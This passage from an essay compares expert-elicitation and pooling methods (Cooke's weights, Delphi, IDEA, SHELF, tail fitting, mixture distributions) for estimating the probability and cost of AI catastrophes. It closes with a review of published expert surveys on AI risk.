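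Each formula is also consistent in a way that the other is not. Suppose a new safety test makes both employees multiply their odds of catastrophe by four. With the linear pool, combining their figures before updating gives 31%, while updating first gives 25%. The logarithmic pool gives 6% in either order. However, the logarithmic pool depends on how the organisers divide up the question. Suppose the employee at 0.1% splits it into 0.09% for cyberattacks and 0.01% for biological attacks, and the employee at 20% splits it into 1% and 19%. Pooling these routes and adding up the results gives 0.8% instead of 1.6%, although neither employee has changed their total. The linear pool stays at 10%. O'Hagan cites a 1985 paper by the statistician Simon French, who reported that no fixed formula can satisfy two reasonable consistency requirements.

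For catastrophe, the linear pool is easier to defend. A regulator who thinks each employee is equally likely to have the right view of the world should act on the average of their probabilities. The same reasoning applies to a single expert who is unsure of the yearly chance of catastrophe, whose probability for the coming year is the mean of the chances they consider possible.

People who combine estimates of quantities often mistakenly average the experts' percentiles instead of their distributions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of one expert who is 90% sure that a number lies between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their limits gives a range from 5 to 6, where both experts think the number is very unlikely to lie. The linear pool, which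 averages the distributions, keeps both original ranges.

### Cooke's weights

Equal weights need no justification and no seed questions. Cooke's method weights each expert by the product of their calibration and informativeness scores, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.

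Suppose two employees have calibration scores of 0.94 and 0.03, and informativeness scores of 1.0 and 1.6. Multiplying each employee's two scores gives 0.94 and 0.048, so the weights are 95% and 5% if both pass the cut-off. Calibration scores often differ by factors of ten or a thousand, and informativeness scores by much less, so the weights depend mostly on calibration. If the well-calibrated employee says 0.1% and the other says 20%, the pooled probability of catastrophe is 1.1%. If their answers were swapped, it would be 19%.

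Cooke and others have repeatedly tested these weights against equal weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, using about 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test the combined distributions. Cooke's weights scored higher on the product of calibration and informativeness in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result like that would occur about one time in a thousand. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and Cooke's weights did better in 42.

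The advantage of Cooke's weights comes from narrower distributions, but their calibration is worse. In the larger set, their average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43, lower than the 0.54 for equal weights. This trade-off suits someone who wants a precise estimate of next year's filter failures. It is less attractive for catastrophe, because a distribution that is slightly too narrow leaves out the extreme values that matter most.

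Cooke invented the method and took part in both analyses. Some earlier work by others was less favourable. Robert Clemen found an advantage in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance, and the larger of two analyses by Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke reply that this work was biased against Cooke's method because it tested the weights by removing one question at a time.

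Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) warn in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* that weighting by performance may give the most influence to experts who are well informed but biased. Among developers' staff, for example, an engineer who knows the filters well may do very well on seed questions about them and still give too low a probability of catastrophe.

### Delphi and IDEA

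Probabilistic Delphi uses Delphi's rounds of private answers and anonymous feedback to elicit probability distributions from experts who usually never meet. The organisers then combine the final distributions with a formula, often a simple average. Soares and colleagues describe a study in which three melanoma specialists estimated how often the cancer would spread to certain parts of the body. After the first round, the specialists saw one another's anonymous figures and reasons and revised their own estimates. The researchers then averaged the results.

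Delphi can include many more people than a SHELF session, and a junior employee can disagree with an executive without either knowing it. But the experts can't easily question one another or clear up misunderstandings. Their answers often converge over the rounds, but convergence does not always make them more accurate. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, Burgman and colleagues) cites research suggesting that experts need to see each other's reasons, as well as the figures, for their judgements to improve.

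The IDEA protocol adds a real discussion to Delphi. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. *Investigate.* Each expert studies the evidence and gives a private estimate.
2. *Discuss.* The facilitator shows the estimates without names, and the experts debate the reasons for their differences.
3. *Estimate.* Each expert privately gives a revised estimate.
4. *Aggregate.* The organisers combine the revised estimates, using equal weights or Cooke's.

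Experts using the IDEA protocol do not have to agree. To estimate a quantity, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. In *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) recommend holding the session by live video when experts are far apart. They used this format for two clinical trials.

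For a single event, experts using IDEA give a lowest and a highest plausible probability, then a best estimate. The limits have no strict meaning, since a one-off event has no true probability that could lie between them. They are mainly there to make experts consider reasons for both higher and lower figures. Hanea and colleagues recommend using only the best estimate in later calculations, and admit that researchers have not properly tested whether giving the limits improves it. Even so, IDEA has a ready-made format for the question "Will this catastrophe happen by the end of 2031?", which SHELF's medians and quartiles do not suit.

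| Method | Contact between experts | Final judgement | How the organisers get one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | None needed | Private | Simple average |
| Cooke's method | None on the answers | Private | Average weighted by seed-question scores |
| Probabilistic Delphi | Anonymous summaries | Private, after several rounds | Usually a simple average |
| IDEA | Discussion | Private, after discussion | Average, with or without Cooke's weights |
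| SHELF | Discussion | Shared, on behalf of RIO | Agreement |

IDEA's private revision is attractive for a company panel because an employee can hear the head of research argue for 0.1%, say little, and still write down 5%. Organisers of a SHELF session could borrow this step by collecting a second set of private judgements just before the experts judge what RIO would believe. This would take a few minutes and improve the check for groupthink. If the private figures are still far apart but the agreed distribution is narrow, the discussion has probably changed what people are willing to say more than what they believe.

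### Three neurologists and ten questions

Williams, Wilson and Wilson made what they describe as the first direct comparison of SHELF and Cooke's method, as part of planning a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. The experts were three consultants in neurology and neurophysiology with eight to 25 years of research experience in the disease. Two had helped write the grant application for the trial.

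In March 2019, the three experts answered ten seed questions about rates of the disease and its diagnosis. Each first gave a median, quartiles and limits privately. They then met, saw the anonymous answers, discussed each question and agreed on a group distribution. To test Cooke's method fairly, Williams and colleagues combined the private answers to each question using weights calculated from the other nine questions.

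They compared the results on three scores. The Brier score here is the squared distance between the median and the truth. The logarithmic score depends on the distribution's probability density at the true answer, and the quadratic score also depends on how concentrated the distribution was. Lower is better for the first two, and higher for the third.

| Score | SHELF | Cooke's method | Equal weights | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
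|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 18.8 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 2,939.8 | 26.9 | 24.7 |
| Logarithmic | 34.9 | 36.3 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 40.2 |
| Quadratic | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

SHELF did best on two of the three scores and Cooke's method did best on the third. Both beat every individual expert on all three. Equal weighting beat every expert on two scores but did slightly worse than Expert 3 on the Brier score.

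Three people and ten questions are far too few to show which method is better. The Brier score also suits these data poorly because four of the questions asked for numbers per 100,000 people instead of percentages, so errors on questions with large numbers count for much more. Expert 1's very high score probably comes from those four questions, where their answers differed notably from the others'.

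The procedure also favoured SHELF. The experts gave their private answers in their own time, without a facilitator, and said afterwards that the explanations at the meeting had helped. On two questions, everyone had guessed too high, and the group came closer to the truth after reconsidering the time period in the question. Cooke's method used only the first, unaided answers, so some of SHELF's advantage may have come from a second attempt at the same questions. The organisers also used the same form of question in both rounds to save time, against SHELF's advice.

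SHELF's distributions were generally narrower than those from the formulas. Based on the scores, this seems justified for the ten seed questions, but Williams and colleagues accept that it could also reflect overconfidence. The group's errors closely followed those of Experts 2 and 3, but not Expert 1's. Williams and colleagues take this as a sign that no single person dominated. The pattern would look much the same if two like-minded experts had overruled the third, although Expert 1's mistakes about scale gave them good reason to do so.

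The formulas had a different drawback on the trial's real questions. One question concerned patients whom the standard test would catch only six months later. Averaging the experts' distributions gave a curve with two peaks, which meant the new test was likely to detect about 80% or nearly 100% of these cases but unlikely to detect about 90%. Williams and colleagues could think of no medical reason for such a gap and thought SHELF's single-peaked curve made more sense.

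### How much discussion helps

Studies of IDEA give some evidence that discussion improves judgement. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a 2018 study in natural resource management, participants changed only about three of their 13 best estimates after discussion, and about two-thirds of those changes brought the estimate closer to the truth. The researchers saw little sign of groupthink, and participants seem to have been more inclined to stick to their first answers than to yield to the group.

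*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* used IDEA to predict whether published scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. After discussion, 80% of individuals moved towards the right answer, but the average move towards it was only about two percentage points larger than the average move away from it.

These results support discussion followed by private revision. They provide less evidence about SHELF's last step, in which the group has to agree. Soares and colleagues caution that consensus can make a distribution artificially narrow, and that using RIO to prevent this takes an experienced facilitator.

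Hanea and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to compare whole protocols, and by 2024 Soares and colleagues had still found little or no evidence for choosing between them. O'Hagan adds that much of the experimental work in psychology tests only a small part of an elicitation, often on psychology students. Without a record of accuracy to rely on, the organisers of a panel on AI can justify their choice by the problems they face, such as experts who are afraid of their managers or who each hold a different piece of the evidence.

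### When the experts do not agree

O'Hagan, one of SHELF's creators and a very experienced facilitator, reports that in his experience experts taking RIO's perspective have always been able to agree on a distribution. GSK's record is more mixed, and Dallow and colleagues describe what its facilitators do when experts do not agree.

Sometimes the experts are answering different questions. One GSK panel split three ways on how well patients would respond to the standard treatment. Two experts were thinking of new patients they saw in primary care, and two were thinking of patients at specialist centres for whom that treatment had already failed. Once the facilitator made clear that the trial would recruit the more severe cases, the panel agreed.

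In another case the disagreement was real. GSK was planning a trial in a rare disease and wanted to know how many patients on a placebo would have a flare-up. To enter the trial, patients needed at least two flare-ups in the previous year and a stable dose of their usual medicine for the last four weeks. One outside physician suspected that doctors, keen to enrol patients, would temporarily cut the usual medicine to cause flare-ups, then restore it in time to meet the four-week requirement. The trial would then fill with stable patients who otherwise rarely had flare-ups. A second outside physician expected properly trained doctors to recruit the patients GSK intended.

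After a long discussion, the panel agreed to produce two distributions, one for the second physician and one for everyone else. GSK calculated the trial's chance of success under each and gave both to the committees that decide on funding, with the reasons. It also reworded the entry rules to make the trick harder. Averaging the two distributions would have hidden a problem that the company could do something about.

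Dallow and colleagues advise against averaging when experts strongly disagree, because the result may not represent anyone's belief. When the experts' private curves largely overlap, they would show the experts a simple average and ask whether it could serve as RIO's distribution. By contrast, Hanea and colleagues note that later descriptions of SHELF use an average when the group can't agree.

### When one number for AI risk hides too much

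Two employees of an AI company could read the same dossier and still give probabilities of catastrophe that differ a hundredfold. Such a gap probably comes from different broad views of how AI will develop, such as whether today's training methods will produce models that deceive their makers, rather than from a detail that one of them missed.

Suppose two employees think that deceptive models would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that the chance is otherwise close to zero. One thinks there is a 1% chance that training produces deceptive models, and the other thinks there is a 90% chance. Their probabilities of catastrophe are 0.2% and 18%, and the average is 9.1%. The ninetyfold difference comes entirely from their disagreement about whether training produces deceptive models, which they could debate for a day without either changing their estimate much.

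A regulator who must choose today and finds both views equally credible needs only the 9.1%, but one who can wait also needs to know the reasoning behind it. A decisive test for deception would move both employees' estimates either to almost zero or to 20%, and the regulator couldn't tell from the merged figure that such a test would be worth paying for. Similarly, Soares and colleagues think consensus methods in medicine may be less appropriate when the decision is whether to fund more research.

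Another problem with averaging is that the result depends on whom the organisers invited. With five employees at 0.2% and one at 18%, the average falls to 3.2%. AI companies tend to attract people who already share their outlook, so the number of employees on each side is poor evidence of which side is right. RIO is supposed to correct for this by weighing arguments instead of people, but if five of the six experts hold one view, they will also largely decide what RIO finds persuasive.

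Hanea and colleagues mention the case for giving decision-makers a set of separate estimates when different schools of thought lead to very different answers. For AI risk, the organisers should do this whenever they can name the assumption that divides the experts. In the example, they would report both final estimates (0.2% and 18%), each employee's probability of deceptive models, and the 20% on which both employees agree. A regulator who gave the more worried employee's view a weight of 30% could then calculate a probability of 5.5%. One distribution is enough where the experts' curves overlap, or where discussion shows that they only had different evidence.

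Separate estimates make it easy for people to pick the one they like. A company could quote 0.2% to its investors and leave out the rest. The organisers can make this harder by also publishing a merged figure with its weights, and by printing every estimate with its assumption. Anyone who quoted 0.2% would then also have to defend the view that the chance of deceptive models is only 1%.

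## Fitting a distribution and checking its consequences

The last step of a SHELF session is to fit a curve to the three probabilities the experts have agreed for RIO and check its implications with them. This works well for most quantities but is much harder for catastrophes, because many curves fit the three judgements almost equally well yet differ enormously at the extremes.

### Least squares and the choice of family

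The software tries several standard families of curves. The curves in a family have the same general shape and differ in a few adjustable numbers, called parameters. A normal curve, for example, has a mean and a standard deviation. For each family, the software looks for the parameters that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (F(xᵢ) − pᵢ)²

Here *xᵢ* is one of the three values the facilitator picked, *pᵢ* is the agreed probability that the truth lies below *xᵢ*, and *F(xᵢ)* is the probability the curve gives for the same event. According to Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, practitioners have largely settled on this approach, called least squares.

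The guide to SHELF's software has an example about the percentage of voters who will choose a certain candidate. The experts agree on a 25% probability that the figure is below 25, 50% that it is below 30 and 75% that it is below 40. The best normal curve gives 28.8%, 45.1% and 77.2%, so its sum is:

(0.288 − 0.25)² + (0.451 − 0.5)² + (0.772 − 0.75)² = 0.0043

A normal curve can't fit these judgements any better because it is symmetrical and they are not. A log Student-t curve, which stretches further on the high side, reduces the sum to 0.0019. Both curves are within five percentage points of every judgement, which is about as precise as such judgements are. But the normal curve implies a 5% chance that the candidate gets more than 50.4% of the vote, while the log Student-t curve implies a 5% chance of more than 64.1%.

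The software labels the family with the smallest sum "best fitting", which sounds more authoritative than it is. According to SHELF's manual page *Fit distributions to elicited probabilities*, with only three judgements this family is likely to be the skew-normal, because it has three parameters to adjust. The developers added the skew-normal in May 2024, according to R-universe's list of changes (2026), so the same three judgements could have had a different "best fitting" curve before then.

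### A rejected curve in the 2014 workshop

O'Hagan's workshop on illness in Britain, which he describes in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, shows how this step is meant to work. For the percentage change in the rate of long-term conditions, the software first fitted a Student-t distribution, which is symmetrical and has thicker tails than the normal. The group rejected it because their judgements were lopsided.

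They replaced it with a lognormal curve that started at −2. O'Hagan pointed out that this curve gave no chance of the rate falling by more than 2%. The experts accepted that this was probably too strict, but thought that RIO could ignore the possibility and that the curve represented their judgements well enough.

That decision was sensible for health service planners, who were mainly worried about the rate going up. A panel on AI catastrophe could not dismiss the far end of the curve so easily, because that is the part it has met to discuss.

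O'Hagan adds that the final curve can't match the judgements perfectly, because most distribution families have two parameters and the experts have given three probabilities. The curves fitted to private judgements matter less, since they mainly serve to start the discussion.

### One set of quartiles, three tails

Suppose a panel of developers' staff has to judge the cost of the worst AI incident in the world between 2027 and 2031. To keep the arithmetic simple, the facilitator asks for RIO's quartiles, and the group agrees on $0.1 billion, $1 billion and $10 billion (figures invented for this example).

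With costs that vary this much, it is easier to work with their base-10 logarithms. The quartiles become 8, 9 and 10. On the same scale $1 trillion is 12, and $100 trillion, which is close to a year's output of the whole world economy, is 14. Because the quartiles are evenly spaced, any symmetrical bell curve centred on 9 can match them exactly, with a sum of squares of zero. Here are three:

- *Normal.* The quartiles of a normal curve lie 0.6745 standard deviations from its centre, so the standard deviation is 1 / 0.6745 = 1.483. A cost of $1 trillion is 3 / 1.483 = 2.02 standard deviations above the centre, and the chance of exceeding it is 2.2%.
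- *Logistic.* The odds of exceeding $10 billion are 1 to 3, and each further tenfold rise in cost divides the odds by three. They are 1 to 27 at $1 trillion, which is a probability of 1/28, or 3.6%.
- *Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom.* The degrees of freedom set how thick the tails are, and fewer means thicker. The quartiles lie 0.7649 units from the centre, so $1 trillion is 3 × 0.7649 = 2.29 units above it, and the chance of exceeding it is 5.3%.

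| Cost of the worst incident | Normal | Logistic | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10 billion | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Over $100 billion | 8.9% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| Over $1 trillion | 2.2% | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| Over $10 trillion | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Over $100 trillion | 0.04% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The experts' judgements support all three columns equally, yet the chance of a $100 trillion incident is about 40 times higher in the last column than in the first. A regulator might tolerate a risk of 1 in 2,700 over five years but would surely not treat 1 in 64 the same way. This wide gap between equally supported estimates is the main technical obstacle to using SHELF for AI catastrophe.

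Two of these curves are standard options in SHELF, where they appear as the lognormal and the log Student-t because SHELF works with the original dollar values. Least squares can't choose between them when both errors are zero. In the voting guide, for example, one expert gives evenly spaced quartiles, and the errors are about 10⁻³¹ for the normal curve and 10⁻¹² for the Student-t, a difference that comes only from the computer's arithmetic.

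The thickness of the Student-t's tails is also a setting rather than an estimate from the judgements, and the software's default is 3 degrees of freedom. Changing it to 5 would lower the chance of a $100 trillion incident from 1.6% to 0.75%. Users can also exclude the log Student-t from the software's choice of best fit. In this example, the software would then pick the lognormal, which gives a chance of 0.04%.

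The expected cost is even more sensitive to the choice of curve. It is about $339 billion for the lognormal curve but infinite for the other two, because their tails shrink too slowly for the mean to be finite. Real losses have some upper limit, which makes the mean finite, but its value then depends heavily on where the organisers set that limit. SHELF spares experts from judging a mean directly, but for a quantity like this one, the calculated mean depends mostly on the chosen curve.

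### Why more judgements do not settle it

Asking for another point further out may not narrow the choice of curve much. Gosling (2008), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, tested this with an imaginary expert whose quartiles exactly matched a normal curve. A Student-t curve and a Cauchy curve, which has extremely thick tails, fitted the same quartiles. Gosling then added the expert's 10th and 90th percentiles and allowed for people often judging probabilities only to the nearest 5% or so. Practically any symmetrical curve with one peak could still fit.

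The AI example has the same problem. The three curves give probabilities of 8.9%, 10.0% and 11.2% that the cost exceeds $100 billion. To choose between them, an employee would have to distinguish a 9% chance from an 11% chance, which few people can do.

Imprecision in the quartiles matters too, even if everyone agrees to use a lognormal curve. Nobody would notice if the range the experts think has a 50% chance of containing the truth really had a 45% or 55% chance, given what they believe. Yet the chance of a $100 trillion incident would be 0.14% with 45% and 0.008% with 55%, a nearly eighteenfold difference.

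The difficulty would remain even with data instead of opinions. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) warns that estimates of very rare events from a fitted curve depend crucially on the curve being right far into the tail, even though ordinary values largely determine its shape. Climate researchers can at least run their models many more times to look for extremes.

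Some statisticians have tried to avoid choosing a family of distributions. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) object that the usual approach forces experts' beliefs into a convenient shape and ignores other curves that fit equally well. Their alternative treats the expert's curve as unknown and calculates how uncertain the facilitator should be about it. Gosling, O'Hagan and Oakley (2007), in *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions*, extended the idea to heavy tails. According to the review *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), they pointed out that an analyst can still underestimate the uncertainty about the tails. These methods better reflect how little the judgements reveal, but they can't supply information about the tail that the experts haven't given.

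Cooke's method uses a distribution that adds as little information as possible to the expert's percentiles. In a paper on that method, Hanea and a co-author note that a standard curve adds information the expert may not agree with. But this distribution needs end points, and for extreme events these matter as much as the choice of curve. If we spread the top quarter of the probability in the AI example evenly on the logarithmic scale, the chance of exceeding $100 trillion is 5% with an upper limit of $1,000 trillion and 1.7% with a limit of $200 trillion.

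The organisers can at least report the uncertainty. *Fitting of distributions to experts' stated beliefs*, an appendix to a study whose experts gave three summaries of each quantity, says the researchers planned in advance to fit two curves because more than one was reasonable. A panel on AI should do the same and name its distribution families before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a company could try several curves and publish the one with the thinnest tail.

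### Reading the tail back to the experts

SHELF uses feedback to guard against a bad fit. Dallow and colleagues report that GSK's facilitators ask about the tails of each expert's curve as well as its centre, and one of their cases shows how this can help. GSK wanted to know how much better a combination of two drugs would treat rhinitis (an inflamed nose, as in hay fever) than one of the drugs alone. A statistical model based on earlier trials gave a real chance that the combination would do worse than the single drug, and a real chance that it would do better than clinicians thought possible. The six experts gave both results almost no probability, because they knew how the drugs worked and how much the illness could improve.

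Those experts had reasons for cutting off the tails, but an employee who hears that the fitted curve gives a 1.6% chance of a $100 trillion incident may have no reason to accept or reject the figure. The same employee might also have accepted 0.04% if the facilitator had read that out instead. People have a weak sense of small probabilities, so they struggle to judge whether such a figure is right, and the first figure they hear may anchor them. Gosling recommends feedback but says it can't remove the imprecision in what experts can judge.

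A conditional question is probably easier to answer. The facilitator can ask, "Suppose you learn that the worst incident cost more than $1 trillion. How likely is it that it cost more than $100 trillion?" The normal curve implies an answer of about 2%, the logistic 11% and the Student-t 30%. Many people who can't tell 0.04% from 1.6% could say whether 2% or 30% was closer to what they believed. The facilitator should ask this before showing any curve, so that the curves don't influence the experts' answer.

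The group still has to judge the chance of exceeding $1 trillion, but the three curves differ by a factor of only about 2.5 at that threshold. A harder problem is that the answer depends on what kind of incident the employee imagines. A failed software update that cost $1 trillion would be very unlikely to cost a hundred times more, while an engineered pandemic might well.

### Asking about the threshold directly

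The organisers could instead skip the curve and ask people directly for the probability that an incident will cost more than $100 trillion. This treats the catastrophe as an event, so the answer doesn't depend on the choice of a family of curves. But this method relies the most on people's sense of small probabilities, because they have to produce the figure themselves. The results of the taxi experiment give little reason to expect them to distinguish 99.6% from 99.96%.

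Comparisons can make the task more concrete. The facilitator might ask whether the employee would rather win a prize if the incident happens or if someone draws the one red ball from a bag of 250. If the employee prefers the bag, the facilitator adds white balls until the choice is difficult. The chance of drawing the red ball is then the employee's estimate for the incident, though employees who have never thought about such odds may change their estimate considerably if asked again a week later.

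Pitcan's calculations show how a convenient assumption can make questions about extreme values look more useful than they are. He considers an expert who suggests example values and rates how plausible each one is, and asks which values would best locate the centre of a normal curve. If errors shrink in proportion to plausibility, the best values are as far from the centre as possible, because ratings of nearly impossible values have hardly any error. If every rating has at least a small fixed error, the best values lie between about 1.1 and 1.6 standard deviations from the centre, and values four standard deviations out are roughly a thousand times worse. This suggests that people's answers about nearly impossible values carry little usable information, although it doesn't directly measure how well they judge catastrophes.

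The threshold probability also has almost no effect on the fitted curve if the organisers just add it to the three other judgements. Suppose the group gives a 1% chance of exceeding $100 trillion. The lognormal curve gives 0.04%, which is about 27 times too low, but the difference is less than one percentage point. Least squares penalises this about as much as a curve that puts 51% below the median instead of 50%. The software lets users give a judgement extra weight, but somebody then has to choose the weight. It is simpler to publish the threshold probability next to the fitted distribution and explain any conflict between them.

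### Giving the catastrophic mechanism its own probability

Fitting a single smooth curve means assuming that the worst incidents are larger versions of ordinary ones. This may be wrong for AI, since a pandemic or a model that nobody can shut down would come about quite differently from an expensive software failure. A mixture distribution gives each kind of incident its own curve and weights the curves by how likely each kind is.

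GSK uses a mixture distribution called "spike and smear" for drugs that may not work. Experts often think a drug may have no effect but can't plausibly do harm. If they have to express this with a single-peaked curve, they tend to shift the whole curve towards better results to keep it away from harm. Dallow and colleagues therefore ask for the probability that the drug has any benefit, and then for a distribution of the benefit assuming it has one. In their illustration, the spike is a 40% probability of exactly no benefit, and the smear spreads the other 60% over the possible benefits. In a real case, a panel gave an 80% chance that a drug would help patients with an illness it had never been tested on.

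Oakley's *Elicit a mixture distribution using the extension method* describes a SHELF app in which the experts give a probability for each of several cases, then a separate distribution of the quantity for each case.

For AI, the panel might define the catastrophic mechanism as either a pandemic started with decisive help from a model or a model that its developer can't shut down for a week. The overall chance of a very expensive incident is then:

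P(cost > c) = q × P(cost > c, if the mechanism operates) + (1 − q) × P(cost > c, if it does not)

Here *q* is the probability that the mechanism operates at some time between 2027 and 2031. Suppose RIO's value for *q* is 1%, and RIO's quartiles for the cost if the mechanism operates are $1 trillion, $10 trillion and $100 trillion. Since $100 trillion is the upper quartile, the cost has a 25% chance of exceeding it if the mechanism operates. The mechanism therefore contributes 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.25% to the probability of a cost above $100 trillion, and this calculation doesn't require a guess about a distant tail.

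Quartiles for all incidents together would not have shown this. If the ordinary incidents have the quartiles from the earlier example, adding the mechanism raises the chance of a cost over $10 billion only from 25% to 25.7%.

The total chance of exceeding $100 trillion still depends on the curve chosen for ordinary incidents. It is 0.29% if that curve is lognormal and 1.8% if it is log Student-t, and most of the 1.8% comes from incidents that were supposed to be ordinary. The facilitator should therefore ask the experts whether an incident could cost $100 trillion without the mechanism. If they can describe how, the mechanism is defined too narrowly. If they are confident that it couldn't, the ordinary curve needs an upper limit below $100 trillion, and the total is then 0.25% whichever family the organisers choose.

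The result now depends on *q*. If *q* were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.025%, and if it were 5%, the result would be 1.25%. This fiftyfold range is slightly wider than the one produced by the choice of curve. The advantage is that the experts can use evidence to argue about *q*, which concerns something specific, whereas they could not have argued sensibly about degrees of freedom. They can also use elaboration to break *q* into steps whose probabilities are large enough to judge.

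GSK's experts have an easier task, because the chance that a drug will fail is rarely tiny. GSK also shows its panels how often drugs at the same stage have succeeded across the industry, and expects anyone who is more hopeful to explain why. No such record exists for catastrophic mechanisms in AI, so a panel that settles on 1% can't check it against a past rate.

A mixture also includes only the mechanisms someone has thought of, and the panel may overlook some, as the car mechanics did. The panel should therefore give a probability for a catastrophic mechanism nobody has named, and record it on its own line so that readers can substitute their own estimate.

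## Estimates of AI risk collected so far

Several groups have asked panels of experts carefully designed questions about AI risk, but most of those experts worked outside the companies that build the most capable models. Employees of those companies have also given probabilities, mainly in interviews, videos and posts, but they did not agree on which event they were estimating or by what date.

### The MIT Delphi study

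In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues published a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts answered online in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them finished all three. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. Experts rated only the ones they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective measures.

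Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | 95% interval | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
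| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, not how unsure the experts were. Saeri and colleagues report that individual experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

The 18 estimates do not determine the probability of at least one catastrophe, which also depends on how the risks are related. If the risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the same disaster would count under every heading, the total could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single estimate. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the total, and they expect the catastrophes to be correlated. Their categories also overlap. For example, a biological weapon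 designed with a model's help fits both of the first two rows.

### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. These thresholds are very unequal. American regulators typically value preventing one death at over $10 million, which would make a million deaths at least a hundred times worse than $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a permanent dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

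The $100 billion threshold is also easier to reach than it sounds, because over five years it averages $20 billion a year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites an estimate that cybercrime already does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An expert who added up losses over the whole period could therefore call AI-assisted cybercrime catastrophic without expecting anything unusual, while one who pictured a single disaster would have to expect a much worse event.

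Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. But "severe" losses still ended at $10 billion, so the scale had no level for a loss of $50 billion.

A regulator therefore can't infer the probability of a million deaths from the panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, because nobody asked the experts for that probability separately. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, the corresponding estimates for AI by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The stricter definition explains some of the difference. Saeri and colleagues also think their experts may have been unusually worried, because some nominated themselves and all rated only their own specialities.

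The response scale may also have raised the answers. Someone who spread 100 points evenly over five levels would give "catastrophic" 20%, which is close to the panel's average for the top two risks. The range-frequency compromise pulls people towards such even spreads. Even with practical safeguards, the panel gave all 24 risks a probability of catastrophe above 5%, including exposure to toxic content and systems that work less well for some groups of people. The experts may have had good reasons for these figures, but the organisers could have tested the scale's effect by giving half of them a version with more levels of minor harm.

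Like SHELF, the study collected private judgements and written reasons, but it had no live discussion, no agreed distribution and no single, precisely defined quantity. The experts received descriptions of the risks rather than a common evidence dossier. People with at least two years' experience at an AI research laboratory could take part, but MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists financial firms, universities, governments and the British and South Korean AI safety institutes as examples of where the panel came from. The published averages combine all the experts' answers, so readers can't separate out the views of developers' staff.

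### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The tournament's experts and superforecasters disagreed more in their long-term forecasts than in their short-term ones. The experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know why they disagreed, so in April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people whose views differed even more.

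The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The project recruited the 11 "concerned" participants, all experts, through staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the wider effective altruism movement, many of whose members give high priority to risks from AI. Over eight weeks, the two groups read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions that would settle their dispute. The median time spent was 80 hours for sceptics and 31 hours for concerned participants.

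The forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. The definition is precise, but the million-year condition cannot be checked within a human lifetime.

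| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The two medians began 250 times apart and ended 167 times apart. The discussion accounted for only part of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their figures, and three of them attributed this to increased attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

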